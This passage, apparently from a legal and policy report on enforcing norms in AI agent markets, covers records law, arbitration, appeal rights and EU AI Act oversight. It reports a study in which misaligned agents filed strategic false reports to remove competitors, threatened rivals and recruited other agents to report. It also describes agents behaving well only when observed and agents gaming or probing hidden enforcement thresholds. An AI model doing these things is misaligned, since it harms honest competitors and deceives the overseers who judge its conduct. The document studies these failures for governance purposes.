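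Interception law depends on whether the observer was part of the conversation. Under the US federal Wiretap Act, a rival's agent can generally record messages sent to it, since one party's consent is enough unless the purpose is a crime or a civil wrong. An outsider who reads messages in transit between the small firm and a customer needs consent from one of them, which the firm's acceptance of the market's terms could supply. California, however, generally requires everyone's consent. The EU's ePrivacy Directive also requires the consent of the users concerned before outsiders monitor communications on public networks, unless a law authorises it. A market that wants to monitor customer chats therefore needs consent from customers as well as sellers.

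### Laws that require records

Other laws penalize companies for keeping too few records. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, managing workers and credit scoring, to log events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A market where agents find work for freelancers might fall into this category, but one for household goods probably doesn't. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that someone else may control the logs a company needs. An owner whose agent trades in someone else's market should therefore secure access to the logs by contract.

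Financial rules set longer retention periods. The EDPB points to EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering that require firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. These rules could apply to a company that holds agents' stakes in escrow.

These duties conflict with privacy law less than they seem to. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a law requires keeping the record or someone needs it for a legal claim. A person who disputes a record's accuracy can have its use restricted while the controller checks it. None of the record-keeping laws above requires the data to be public, readable by competitors or permanent.

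A market could therefore delete raw messages after a few days unless they become evidence, keep case files until the deadline for challenging a verdict has passed, and keep payment records for the five years where those rules apply. A public, permanent list of suspended traders is much harder to defend. A registrar could instead tell other markets only whether an agent is currently suspended, and delete the entry once the suspension and any period for challenging it have ended. This would still stop a suspended agent from moving to another market, but someone would have to run the register and be trusted to delete expired entries.

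## How violations are decided, and how often wrongly

A register of suspended agents is useful only if most of the suspensions were justified. Ye and Steinhardt tested how often peer enforcement leads to unjustified ones, using simulated markets in which half the agents were misaligned and any agent could report any other. The misaligned agents used the reporting system against their rivals. In two of the three markets, the simplest version of the system removed good agents almost as fast as misaligned ones.

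### Three simulated markets

In the social media market, each agent advertises a product and 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best. In the chatbot market, two agents at a time answer the same request, and five simulated users choose between the answers. In the fishing market, up to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each can take up to 100 fish per round. The fish reproduce, but if fewer than 100 remain, the fishery collapses and no agent earns anything after that. Each run lasts up to 15 rounds.

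The researchers produced bad agents in two ways. In some runs, they trained a model further on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which concerned markets or reporting. In others, they used instructions ranging from an order to win at all costs to an explicit suggestion to get competitors removed by reporting them.

The agents trained on bad advice are the more worrying group. They were instructed to follow the norms and had not been trained to misuse reports, but they still broke the norms more often than the good agents. In the social media and chatbot markets, they also filed a much higher share of false reports. One wrote in its reasoning that another agent's product competed with its own and that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened competitors in private messages or asked other agents to file reports.

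In the fishing market, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes reduces everyone else's catch, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offenders. In the other two markets, a selfish agent gains from the removal of any competitor. Ye and Steinhardt take the difference in accuracy between the markets as evidence that the false reports were strategic. Agents ordered to win at all costs made false reports even in the fishing market, and those reports eliminated most of the agents within three rounds.

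The result held up with a second family of models, and the number of competitors made no clear difference. The chatbot figures deserve some caution because agents rarely filed reports until the researchers added a reminder to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Every agent got the reminder, but mentioning the two together may have encouraged some of the abuse.

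### Five ways to handle a report

The simplest mechanism, called Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. A second, called Checked, has a small language model read the norms, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's last three rounds of actions. The model removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. Checked doesn't penalize false reporters, who can try again in the next round. A third mechanism, Backfire, therefore removes the reporter whenever the check rejects a report, but this punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a lie.

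RepVote keeps a record of each reporter's reliability:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the check upheld and f is the number it rejected. The researchers set α to 2 and β to 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3. When an agent files a report, the system adds the reporting agent's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the check runs only when that score reaches 2/3. A single report is therefore enough only if the reporting agent's reputation is at least as high as a newcomer's.

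An agent can still exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. As long as it files two valid reports for each false one, it stays at or above its starting reputation. EscRepVote makes each further false report cost more than the one before:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

An agent that has filed two valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 4/7, or about 0.57, under RepVote. Under EscRepVote with k = 3, the two false reports count as 3 × (1 + 2) = 9, so its reputation is 4/14, or about 0.29. Two reports from agents with a reputation of 0.57 trigger a check, but it takes three from agents at 0.29. The difference grows as an agent files more reports. Out of 300 reports, an agent can file 100 false ones under RepVote without falling below its starting reputation, but only nine under EscRepVote.

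The penalty keeps escalating for honest agents too. If 5% of an agent's reports fail the check, its reputation is about 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. This matters little in a 15-round experiment, but a market that runs for years would need to let old mistakes expire, or its most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence.

### No mechanism wins everywhere

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds. They divide the area under that curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and higher is better. The first three columns below are for agents trained on bad advice and insecure code, and the last is for agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

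| | Social media | Chatbot | Fishing | Chatbot, instructed abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

Backfire does best against blatant abuse, because it removes every agent that the check catches lying. It does worse than chance in the chatbot market with trained bad agents, where good agents are also removed because of their own mistakes and the checker's. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of market and bad agent. That makes it the sensible choice for a designer who does not know what kind of agents will join, but it does not show that EscRepVote is accurate enough to take people's money.

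Every mechanism except Naive depends on one central verifier. Reputation only determines which reports the verifier reads, and it is based on the verifier's earlier answers. If the verifier rejects a true report, the violator stays and the honest reporter loses reputation. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could target the verifier directly, but they did not test this. Tomašev and colleagues, quoted by Chaffer and colleagues, want independent bodies to supply AI judges and strictly assess their performance.

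The experiment also relied on a language model to decide which agents had broken the rules. This larger model labelled each agent as a violator or not, and a more expensive judge model agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents. Most of the disagreements were violations that the first model had missed. A more serious difficulty for legal purposes is that an agent counts as a violator if it broke any norm in any round. If a rival invents a charge against an agent that broke a different rule earlier, the experiment counts the agent's removal as correct, although a trader disputing that particular charge would not accept this.

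The researchers also note that their markets are simplified, that their agents are either good or bad, and that they varied only how the system weighs reports. Removal was the only penalty, although they suggest that temporary suspension or reduced visibility would make mistakes less harmful.

An agent that behaves well only when observed would escape any verifier that judges observed conduct. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argue in *Norms at a Price* (2026) that training based on scored behaviour cannot rule out such an agent. A market's measured detection rate could therefore be high while leaving out all of these violations.

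### Why most removals can be wrong

Suppose that 10 of the 100 selling agents in the earlier example break the norms, and that the system removes 80% of violators and 10% of innocent agents. These rates are illustrative, but many people would consider them respectable. The system would remove 8 of the 10 violators and 9 of the 90 innocent agents, so 9 of its 17 removals would be wrong.

The same rates give much better results in a population like Ye and Steinhardt's, where half the agents are bad. The system would then remove 40 violators and 5 innocent agents, so only one removal in nine would be wrong. A vendor that tests its AI judge on a population full of violators can therefore report figures that are accurate but of little use for predicting how the judge would perform in an ordinary market.

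Civil judges in the US and England usually ask whether a fact is more likely than not. In the market with ten violators, the removal of the small firm's agent is not enough on its own to show that the agent probably broke the rules. The operator would have to produce the listings and show what was misleading about them.

For only one in twenty removals to be wrongful, the market would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to just under 0.5%. It could also require a second judge to agree before it removes an agent. If the second judge has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, the system removes 6.4 violators and 0.9 innocent agents on average. That is a large improvement, although the system removes one or two fewer violators than it would with a single judge. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

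Errors also accumulate over time. An innocent agent with a 1% chance of wrongful removal each month has an 11% chance over a year.

### What a verdict counts as in law

A verdict's legal force matters when an owner sues to get a stake back, or when the amount claimed from the owner exceeds what the market holds. Depending on the market's terms, a court might treat the verdict as a contractual determination, an expert decision or an arbitral award. This classification affects how easily an innocent owner can overturn a wrong verdict.

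In a contractual determination, the contract lets one party decide whether something has happened. For example, the terms might let an operator suspend any agent it finds to have made a misleading claim, and the operator might use an AI judge to make that finding. English courts do not automatically accept such findings. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an employer denied a widow a death benefit because it had concluded that her husband, an engineer lost at sea, had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court rejected the finding because such a serious conclusion needed stronger evidence than the employer had. An operator could face a similar objection if it found a trader dishonest based on a model's one-line explanation. US courts can use the implied duty of good faith to limit such findings in some of the same ways, though they often read the duty narrowly.

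In an expert decision, both sides refer a particular question, such as the value of some shares, to an independent person. English courts generally hold the parties to the answer even if it is mistaken, unless the expert was dishonest or did something other than what the contract required. This could suit a narrow technical question, such as whether a battery lasts as long as its listing claims, but it is much less suitable when the operator owns the judge.

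The expert also has to follow the agreed method. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector's result was not binding because the inspector had used a different test from the one in the contract, even though it was more accurate. If a market's terms name a particular model as the judge and the operator replaces it with a better one without telling participants, the new model's verdicts may not be binding.

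An arbitral award is the most powerful of these. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 parties, courts enforce awards made in other countries, with limited exceptions. The US Federal Arbitration Act is similarly deferential. The law professor David Horton says in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts can overturn an award only if the arbitrators exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrators' reasoning.

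A market therefore has an incentive to call its AI judge an arbitrator. But if courts accepted the label, they would protect the judge's wrong verdicts too, and the nine innocent owners in the example could lose even if they proved that their listings were accurate.

Calling a process arbitration should not be enough to make it arbitration. US law has no clear definition of the term, but Bloomberg Government reports that Supreme Court precedents describe a written contract, consent, and a private process before a neutral third party. An operator's own judge is hardly neutral if the operator keeps the forfeited stakes, and a judge controlled by a consortium of competitors has a similar problem. A term that makes the judge's finding "final" is not necessarily an agreement to arbitrate.

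Under the New York Convention, a court can also refuse to enforce an award if the losing party had no proper notice or could not present its case. The small firm learned about its case only when its orders stopped. A market that wanted an enforceable award would have to notify the owner and hear both sides before deciding, which would remove much of the speed that makes automated enforcement attractive.

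### Whether an arbitrator must be human

Dutch law requires arbitrators to be human, as does French law for domestic arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act and the New York Convention do not address whether an arbitrator must be human. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the US act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include an agreement to let a machine decide. But she questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

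The disputes so far concern human arbitrators who relied too much on AI. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. The arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars, and AI had fabricated every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

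The court reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide. It did not ban AI assistance, and it might have upheld the award if the arbitrator had checked the citations. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec rule closely resembles a New York Convention ground for refusing to enforce an award when the procedure departs from what the parties agreed. Courts elsewhere may therefore find the case useful, although most require a serious defect.

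This reasoning does not quite fit a market's AI judge, because the traders agreed to be judged by it and no human arbitrator delegated anything to it. But the court also doubted that AI can exercise discretion, and worried about hidden biases, confidentiality and public confidence. Those concerns are stronger when no human makes the decision.

US courts may be more tolerant. Horton doubts that a fabricated citation alone would overturn an award. In *LaPaglia v Valve*, a claimant alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case. Some of his evidence was rather weak. His lawyer's clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph looked AI-written, and it answered that features such as the awkward phrasing suggested it was (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on the allegation, because the case raised no question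 of federal law and the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold. A small firm fighting over a frozen stake could easily face the same obstacle and have to go to a state court.

Arbitration providers have been more careful than the designers of agent markets. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and they check that the system has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then revises the result if necessary and issues the award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Aceris Law reports that the developers trained the system on more than 1,500 real construction awards. The association says that a case takes 30 to 45 days with the tool, down from 60 to 75. Even the shorter time is very slow for a market that suspends agents in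 seconds.

California's legislators wanted a stricter rule. Under their bill SB 574, as quoted in the Daily Journal, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. According to the Daily Journal, this would make the association's tool virtually unusable in the state. The bill passed the State Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 75–0. It went to the governor after the Assembly vote on August 31, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). Horton warns that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law. The quoted rule applies only to arbitrators, so a market could probably avoid it by presenting its AI verdicts as contractual determinations and accepting closer court review.

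Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI judges could still be cheaper and faster than humans, and could help when two businesses cannot find a person both consider impartial. They worry about what happens when the AI is wrong. A human judge can face consequences for misconduct or gross errors, but it is unclear who would face them if an independent AI arbiter were at fault.

### Juries that hold tokens

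Kleros, a blockchain-based dispute system, uses human jurors instead. People deposit the project's tokens for a chance to serve, and the system selects jurors at random, favoring those with larger deposits. Jurors who vote with the majority earn money, while those in the minority can lose part of their deposit. A smart contract then carries out the result.

Chaffer and colleagues describe an early test of Kleros in which users submitted pictures of dogs to a list and could earn a bounty for getting a picture of something else accepted. A user called Ricky got a picture of a white cat in snow onto the list and claimed the bounty. The rules required the image to "clearly show" a cat, and Kleros argued that this one did not. The jurors agreed, although the picture was plainly of a cat. Chaffer and colleagues see the case as a success for human interpretation, because jurors settled what the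 standard meant. But the jurors may not have been neutral, since they held tokens issued by Kleros, which was contesting Ricky's claim.

The payment rule also has a weakness, because it rewards jurors for predicting what other jurors will say. This works well when the evidence is clear and everyone looks at it. But when the evidence is thin or the accused is unpopular, a juror's safest vote may be for whatever the others are likely to believe.

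Chaffer and colleagues also discuss AETHER, a design in which a rotating committee of agents judges results. Only agents with high "intelligence" scores and a record of compliance can sit on it. They think this would make the committee expert and neutral. In the market of 100 sellers, however, the highest-ranked agents may well belong to the small firm's strongest competitors, who gain from its suspension.

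A human arbitrator can turn a token jury's answer into an arbitral award, but a smart contract carrying out the answer is not enough to make it one. In a rental dispute in Mexico, the parties agreed that an arbitrator would put the case to Kleros and include the jurors' answer in the award, and a court there enforced the award in 2021. Unlike the arbitrator in Quebec, this one was following the procedure the parties had chosen. A market without an operator could use the same arrangement, but its terms would have to provide for appointing a human arbitrator before any dispute began.

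## Reasons, human review and appeal

Most suspended traders will never reach a court or an arbitrator. The small firm in the example mainly wants to know why it lost its place, and to have a human review the evidence and lift the suspension. EU law contains rights of this kind, but they are spread across several statutes, each protecting a particular group, and the firm may not belong to any of those groups.

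### Decisions that software makes about people

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A market would normally rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, but it must then let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. A sole trader who loses most of their income through a suspension would have a good claim to these safeguards, but a limited company would not, because the GDPR protects only people.

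In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score to the person, and the bank often could not.

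Peer enforcement splits a decision in much the same way. One program calculates a suspicion score, another keeps the register of suspended agents, and a market acts on both. After *SCHUFA*, whoever runs the score or the register may count as making the decision if markets nearly always follow that score or register. A rival's report is less likely to count as the decision if a judge checks it first, but it does determine the outcome in a system that removes every reported agent.

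In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not meet that standard, but the company did not have to disclose its algorithm. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

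### The Uber rulings

The closest precedent for suspending an agent is a Dutch case about Uber drivers. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud, and the drivers went to court in Amsterdam to find out why. Uber replied that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases. The District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how well qualified the reviewers were, and there was no sign that anyone had spoken to the drivers.

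The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the decisions and rejected trade secrecy as a reason for refusing. Later that year, a court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully. In a related case, the District Court had found that another company, Ola, made automated decisions when its software deducted money from drivers' earnings for invalid trips, which is about as close as the case law comes to an automated fine.

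A market therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" on the AI judge's verdicts. If one employee approves 600 suspensions in an eight-hour day, each gets 48 seconds. A real review needs a person who has the evidence, time and authority to disagree, and who has preferably heard the trader's side.

But the drivers' victory was limited. They won mainly information, two years after the first ruling, and Uber was an easy defendant to identify. Their method may also become harder to use. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package to cut compliance costs, would amend the GDPR. It would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal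 would weaken workers' data rights, and points to the Uber drivers' use of access requests. The changes are not yet law.

### Rights that depend on the platform

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, is more useful to a company because a "recipient of the service" can be a legal person. Under Article 17, a host that restricts someone over content that is illegal or breaks the host's terms must give reasons by the time the restriction begins. A host would breach that duty if it let the small firm find out only when its orders stopped. The statement of reasons must cover the facts, the term at issue, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision.

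Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and bars them from deciding those complaints by software alone. Under Article 21, the firm can then take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision does not bind the platform.

These rights fit a suspension for a misleading listing quite well. They fit less well when the market suspends an agent for cancelling too many orders, because that complaint is about conduct, not content. Small operators, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21. No host has to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content, and an operator might argue that this exception covers a misbehaving sales agent.

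The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 fills part of this gap. It requires online marketplaces to give business users reasons for a suspension on any ground. Marketplaces must also give those users a chance to clarify the facts through a complaints process, though small operators don't have to run one. The regulation covers only businesses that sell to consumers. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed repealing the regulation but keeping its provisions on reasons and complaints until the end of 2032. The repeal is not yet law either, so the regulation still applies.

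People who work through apps have the strongest protection on paper. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. They can lose their income overnight when a platform suspends or closes their account.

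Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). In the states that missed it, a worker cannot ordinarily enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can. The directive could eventually help a freelance translator whose agent finds jobs on a labour platform, but not a firm whose agent sells batteries.

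Article 86 of the AI Act gives an affected person a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't cover ordinary trading. The decision must also have an adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. In June, the Council gave final approval to changes to the Act that postpone the main rules for these systems to December 2027 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), so the right may have little practical effect before then.

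### Private power in the United States

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process restrains governments, not private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), an electricity company cut off a customer who said she had received no notice or hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the guarantee did not apply, even though the state heavily regulated the company. An agent market has weaker ties to the state than an electricity supplier does. The guarantee would apply if a public agency ran the market or ordered the suspension.

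California courts apply a doctrine of fair procedure to some private bodies. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000), an insurer removed a doctor from its list of preferred providers without giving a reason, as its contract allowed. The doctor alleged that other organisations then dropped him. The California Supreme Court held that he could be entitled to fair procedure despite the contract, if the insurer was so powerful that removal would significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), which concerned a private university, the same court said that fair procedure requires at least notice of the charges and a meaningful opportunity to respond. It did not require a live hearing with cross-examination.

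A suspended seller could make a similar argument if most buyers' agents used one market, or if every market followed the same register. It is unclear whether a court would extend the doctrine that far, and most of the country has no doctrine as strong. Courts elsewhere often ask only whether a private association followed its own rules and acted in good faith. Some newer rules protect individuals. Seattle, for instance, generally requires companies to give app-based workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them.

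### A company suspended by a protocol

Suppose the small firm is a limited company selling components to other businesses, and smart contracts with no operator suspend its agent. The GDPR does not protect the company, the Platform-to-Business Regulation does not cover its sales, and the directive on platform work does not apply. The Digital Services Act places its duties on a provider, but there may be no provider here. In California, the firm would have to find a powerful private body to sue.

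A company that runs the website through which sellers reach the protocol might count as a provider. But it could be held responsible only for restrictions it imposed itself, and it may be unable to lift a suspension recorded on the blockchain. The suspended firm would then have only the rights promised in the entry terms and any that contract or competition law could add. Designers who want companies to have a right of appeal will have to write one into those terms.

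### Hidden triggers and stated reasons

A right to reasons can conflict with the hidden, changing triggers that Tomašev and colleagues favour, because explaining why an agent was halted can reveal the trigger. If agents know that a circuit breaker halts any agent that makes more than 500 trades a minute, a capable one will make 499 to avoid being halted.

Institutional AI's published manifest makes a sanction easy to check, but it also lets agents adjust their behavior to just meet its thresholds. In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, one condition for relief from a penalty was a concentration index of 0.65 or less. With two firms, one can supply about 77% of a product and still meet that condition. Pierucci and colleagues list this kind of threshold gaming among the loopholes that researchers should test for.

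Keeping the limit secret is also less reliable than it sounds. An agent that knows only that the limit lies between 0 and 1,000 trades a minute can find it in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. Some attempts will bring a penalty, but agents with different owners can share the penalties and the results. An explanation of the kind suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could reveal the limit at once, because it might tell the owner what lower figure would have been acceptable. Frequent changes to the limit make such knowledge out of date.

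The best compromise is to separate what starts an investigation from what justifies a penalty. A hidden trigger might select the small firm's listings for inspection. To justify a penalty, the AI judge would then have to find a misleading claim and quote both the claim and the published norm in its statement of reasons. The firm could contest that finding without knowing what triggered the inspection. Tax authorities work roughly this way. They don't publish how they select people for audits, but they do have to explain the tax they demand.

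This fails when crossing the hidden threshold is itself the offence. An owner cannot dispute a finding that its agent traded "too fast" without knowing how fast is allowed. The market should then either publish the limit or use the hidden one only to slow the agent briefly, with no fine or mark on its record. It could also disclose old triggers after replacing them, and show current ones in confidence to an independent reviewer. The reviewer would matter most where the operator competes with the agent's owner.

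### Agents that answer for themselves

Even when an owner receives good reasons, it may have little to say in reply because it never saw the listing its agent wrote. The agent can often give a better account of what happened. Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in accountability by explaining their conduct and demanding explanations from others. For each task, an agent would need to record the circumstances at each decision, the options it considered, why it chose one and what happened.

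They illustrate this with an imaginary earthquake rescue. A supply robot arrives hours late, and the human operator asks why. The robot had given way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle not on its map. The operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. It answers that a norm allowed this only for high-priority missions whose maps were at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour. A fine would have punished the robot for following a bad rule and left the rule in place.

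An agent market could use the same kind of exchange to restore a hearing to the enforcement process. Before suspending the small firm's agent, the AI judge could send it the accusation and the evidence and give it a minute to answer. The agent might produce a battery test certificate or ask its accuser which claim was false. This would take very little time and could prevent some of the false positives that reporting systems produce.

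Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda rather than a working system, and they note that language models may hallucinate when helping with these tasks. An explanation a model writes afterwards may be plausible but wrong, so records made at the time should carry more weight. An agent's admission, even one made in half a second, might also count against its owner for months if the law treats the agent as the owner's tool. The market's terms should let owners correct what their agents concede, and an exchange between two programs should not replace a person's right to a human review.

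Agents can also file complaints with almost no effort, which could overwhelm any human reviewer. The Digital Services Act already partly addresses this by requiring platforms, after a warning, to suspend for a reasonable period the handling of complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones.

### When breaking a rule is a reason to change it

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that when an agent breaks a rule on purpose, an enforcement system should find out why. They distinguish four types of intentional violation.

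| Type | Their example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Penalty, and a check on the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A record of the breach, with the penalty waived or reduced |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that promote breast self-examination, and accept being banned | Penalty, and a record for whoever reviews the rules |
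| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter | Penalty, with no influence on reform of the rule |

An agent commits civil disobedience only if it breaks a rule openly, explains why the rule should change and accepts the penalty. Suppose the battery market's norms require an outdated test that overstates the capacity of old designs. An agent publishes results from a newer test, explains why, and pays the fine. If the agents of 30 different owners do the same, that is good evidence that the norm is bad. Accepting the fine shows sincerity only if it costs the owner something.

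An agent that breaks a norm because the law requires it to should be exempt from the penalty. Keeping the rules separate from the policy on penalties, as Slavkovik and colleagues do, makes this possible. The system can record the violation and waive the penalty, so whoever can amend the norm can still see that it conflicts with the law.

The scheme does little to help the small firm, because the firm denies breaking any rule. If the monitor wrongly finds a breach and the system does not accept the agent's explanation, the system classifies the case as a direct violation by default. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the institution as infallible and leave the process for contesting its decisions to future work. A protest record can therefore supplement an appeal but not replace it.

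### Sanctions in seconds, appeals in weeks

In the Cournot experiment, a suspension could last for five rounds of trading. If the rounds were short, the suspension would end before a human had opened the appeal. A successful appeal could clear the firm's record and return its money, but it could not restore the sales the firm had lost.

Courts can grant temporary orders before a full hearing. In May 2019, days before the European election, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a small party's page until the vote was over. A trader will usually find such an order harder to get, and the legal fees may exceed the amount at stake. US courts require a likelihood of irreparable harm. Ordinary lost sales seldom qualify because money can make up for them later, but a threat to the survival of the business may.

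Interim relief would therefore work better as part of the market's own rules. A sensible test compares the expected harm of lifting a suspension during an appeal with the expected harm of keeping it. Let p be the probability that the agent broke the norm, h the daily harm to others if a guilty agent keeps trading, and l the daily loss to an innocent owner from a suspension. The suspension should continue only if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × l.

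In the earlier illustration, 8 of 17 removals were correct, so p is about 47%. If a suspension costs the firm $500 a day, continuing it makes sense only when the listing would do more than about $560 of harm a day. A doubtful claim about battery life may do less harm than that. An agent that is breaking into other people's computers will do many times more, and the market should stop it at once.

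The market can also use milder measures than suspension. It can remove only the disputed listing, hold the revenue from that product in escrow, or freeze only as much of the stake as the largest possible fine. A suspension could also lapse after 48 hours unless a human confirms it, so that the operator bears the consequences of its own delay. Under Institutional AI, the manifest would need an extra standing for agents under appeal.

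If nobody operates the system, its designers have to build in the delay beforehand. A smart contract could hold a forfeited stake for 60 days before paying it out, and return it if an arbitrator named in the entry terms finds for the owner within that time. The firm would still lose sales while it waited, but the stake would still be available to return.

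## Human oversight and regulatory duties when no one runs the system

A delay before a smart contract pays out a stake protects a trader only if somebody builds it in before launch. AI regulation is meant to bring about such precautions by giving duties to particular people and companies in advance. The EU AI Act gives these duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. Either can be a person, a company or another body, but not software.

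### What providers and deployers must do

The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

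In a high-risk agent market, the provider would have to build a way to reverse a suspension. The deployer would have to appoint someone who understands the evidence and is allowed to overrule the AI judge. Outside the high-risk category, the Act requires much less. It bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 it has generally required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

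The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, so agents are not a separate category. The Commission calls its views preliminary, and the document does not address who the provider is when agents from different companies act as a group.

### When an enforcement system is high-risk

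Some enforcement software is not an AI system under the Act. The definition covers only systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. An AI judge that reads listings clearly meets this definition. A smart contract that freezes a stake when the judge triggers it does not meet it on its own, but a regulator would probably consider the two together because neither is much use without the other.

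Whether the system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Osmond (2026) overstates the law in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* by writing that agents in finance and law "invariably" qualify as high-risk. The Act's high-risk uses do not include policing battery listings, but the same AI judge could become high-risk in at least three ways.

A labour platform might use an enforcement agent to evaluate freelancers or end their contracts. A market might call such an agent an arbitrator. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps apply the law to facts in alternative dispute resolution, so a market that seeks the legal force of arbitration for the agent's decisions may have to accept the duties of a provider of high-risk AI.

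The third way is to police agents that help run infrastructure such as an electricity grid, where the AI judge might count as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed that term. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A designer who sells peer enforcement as protection for the grid may therefore take on duties that a competitor avoids by selling similar software to improve efficiency.

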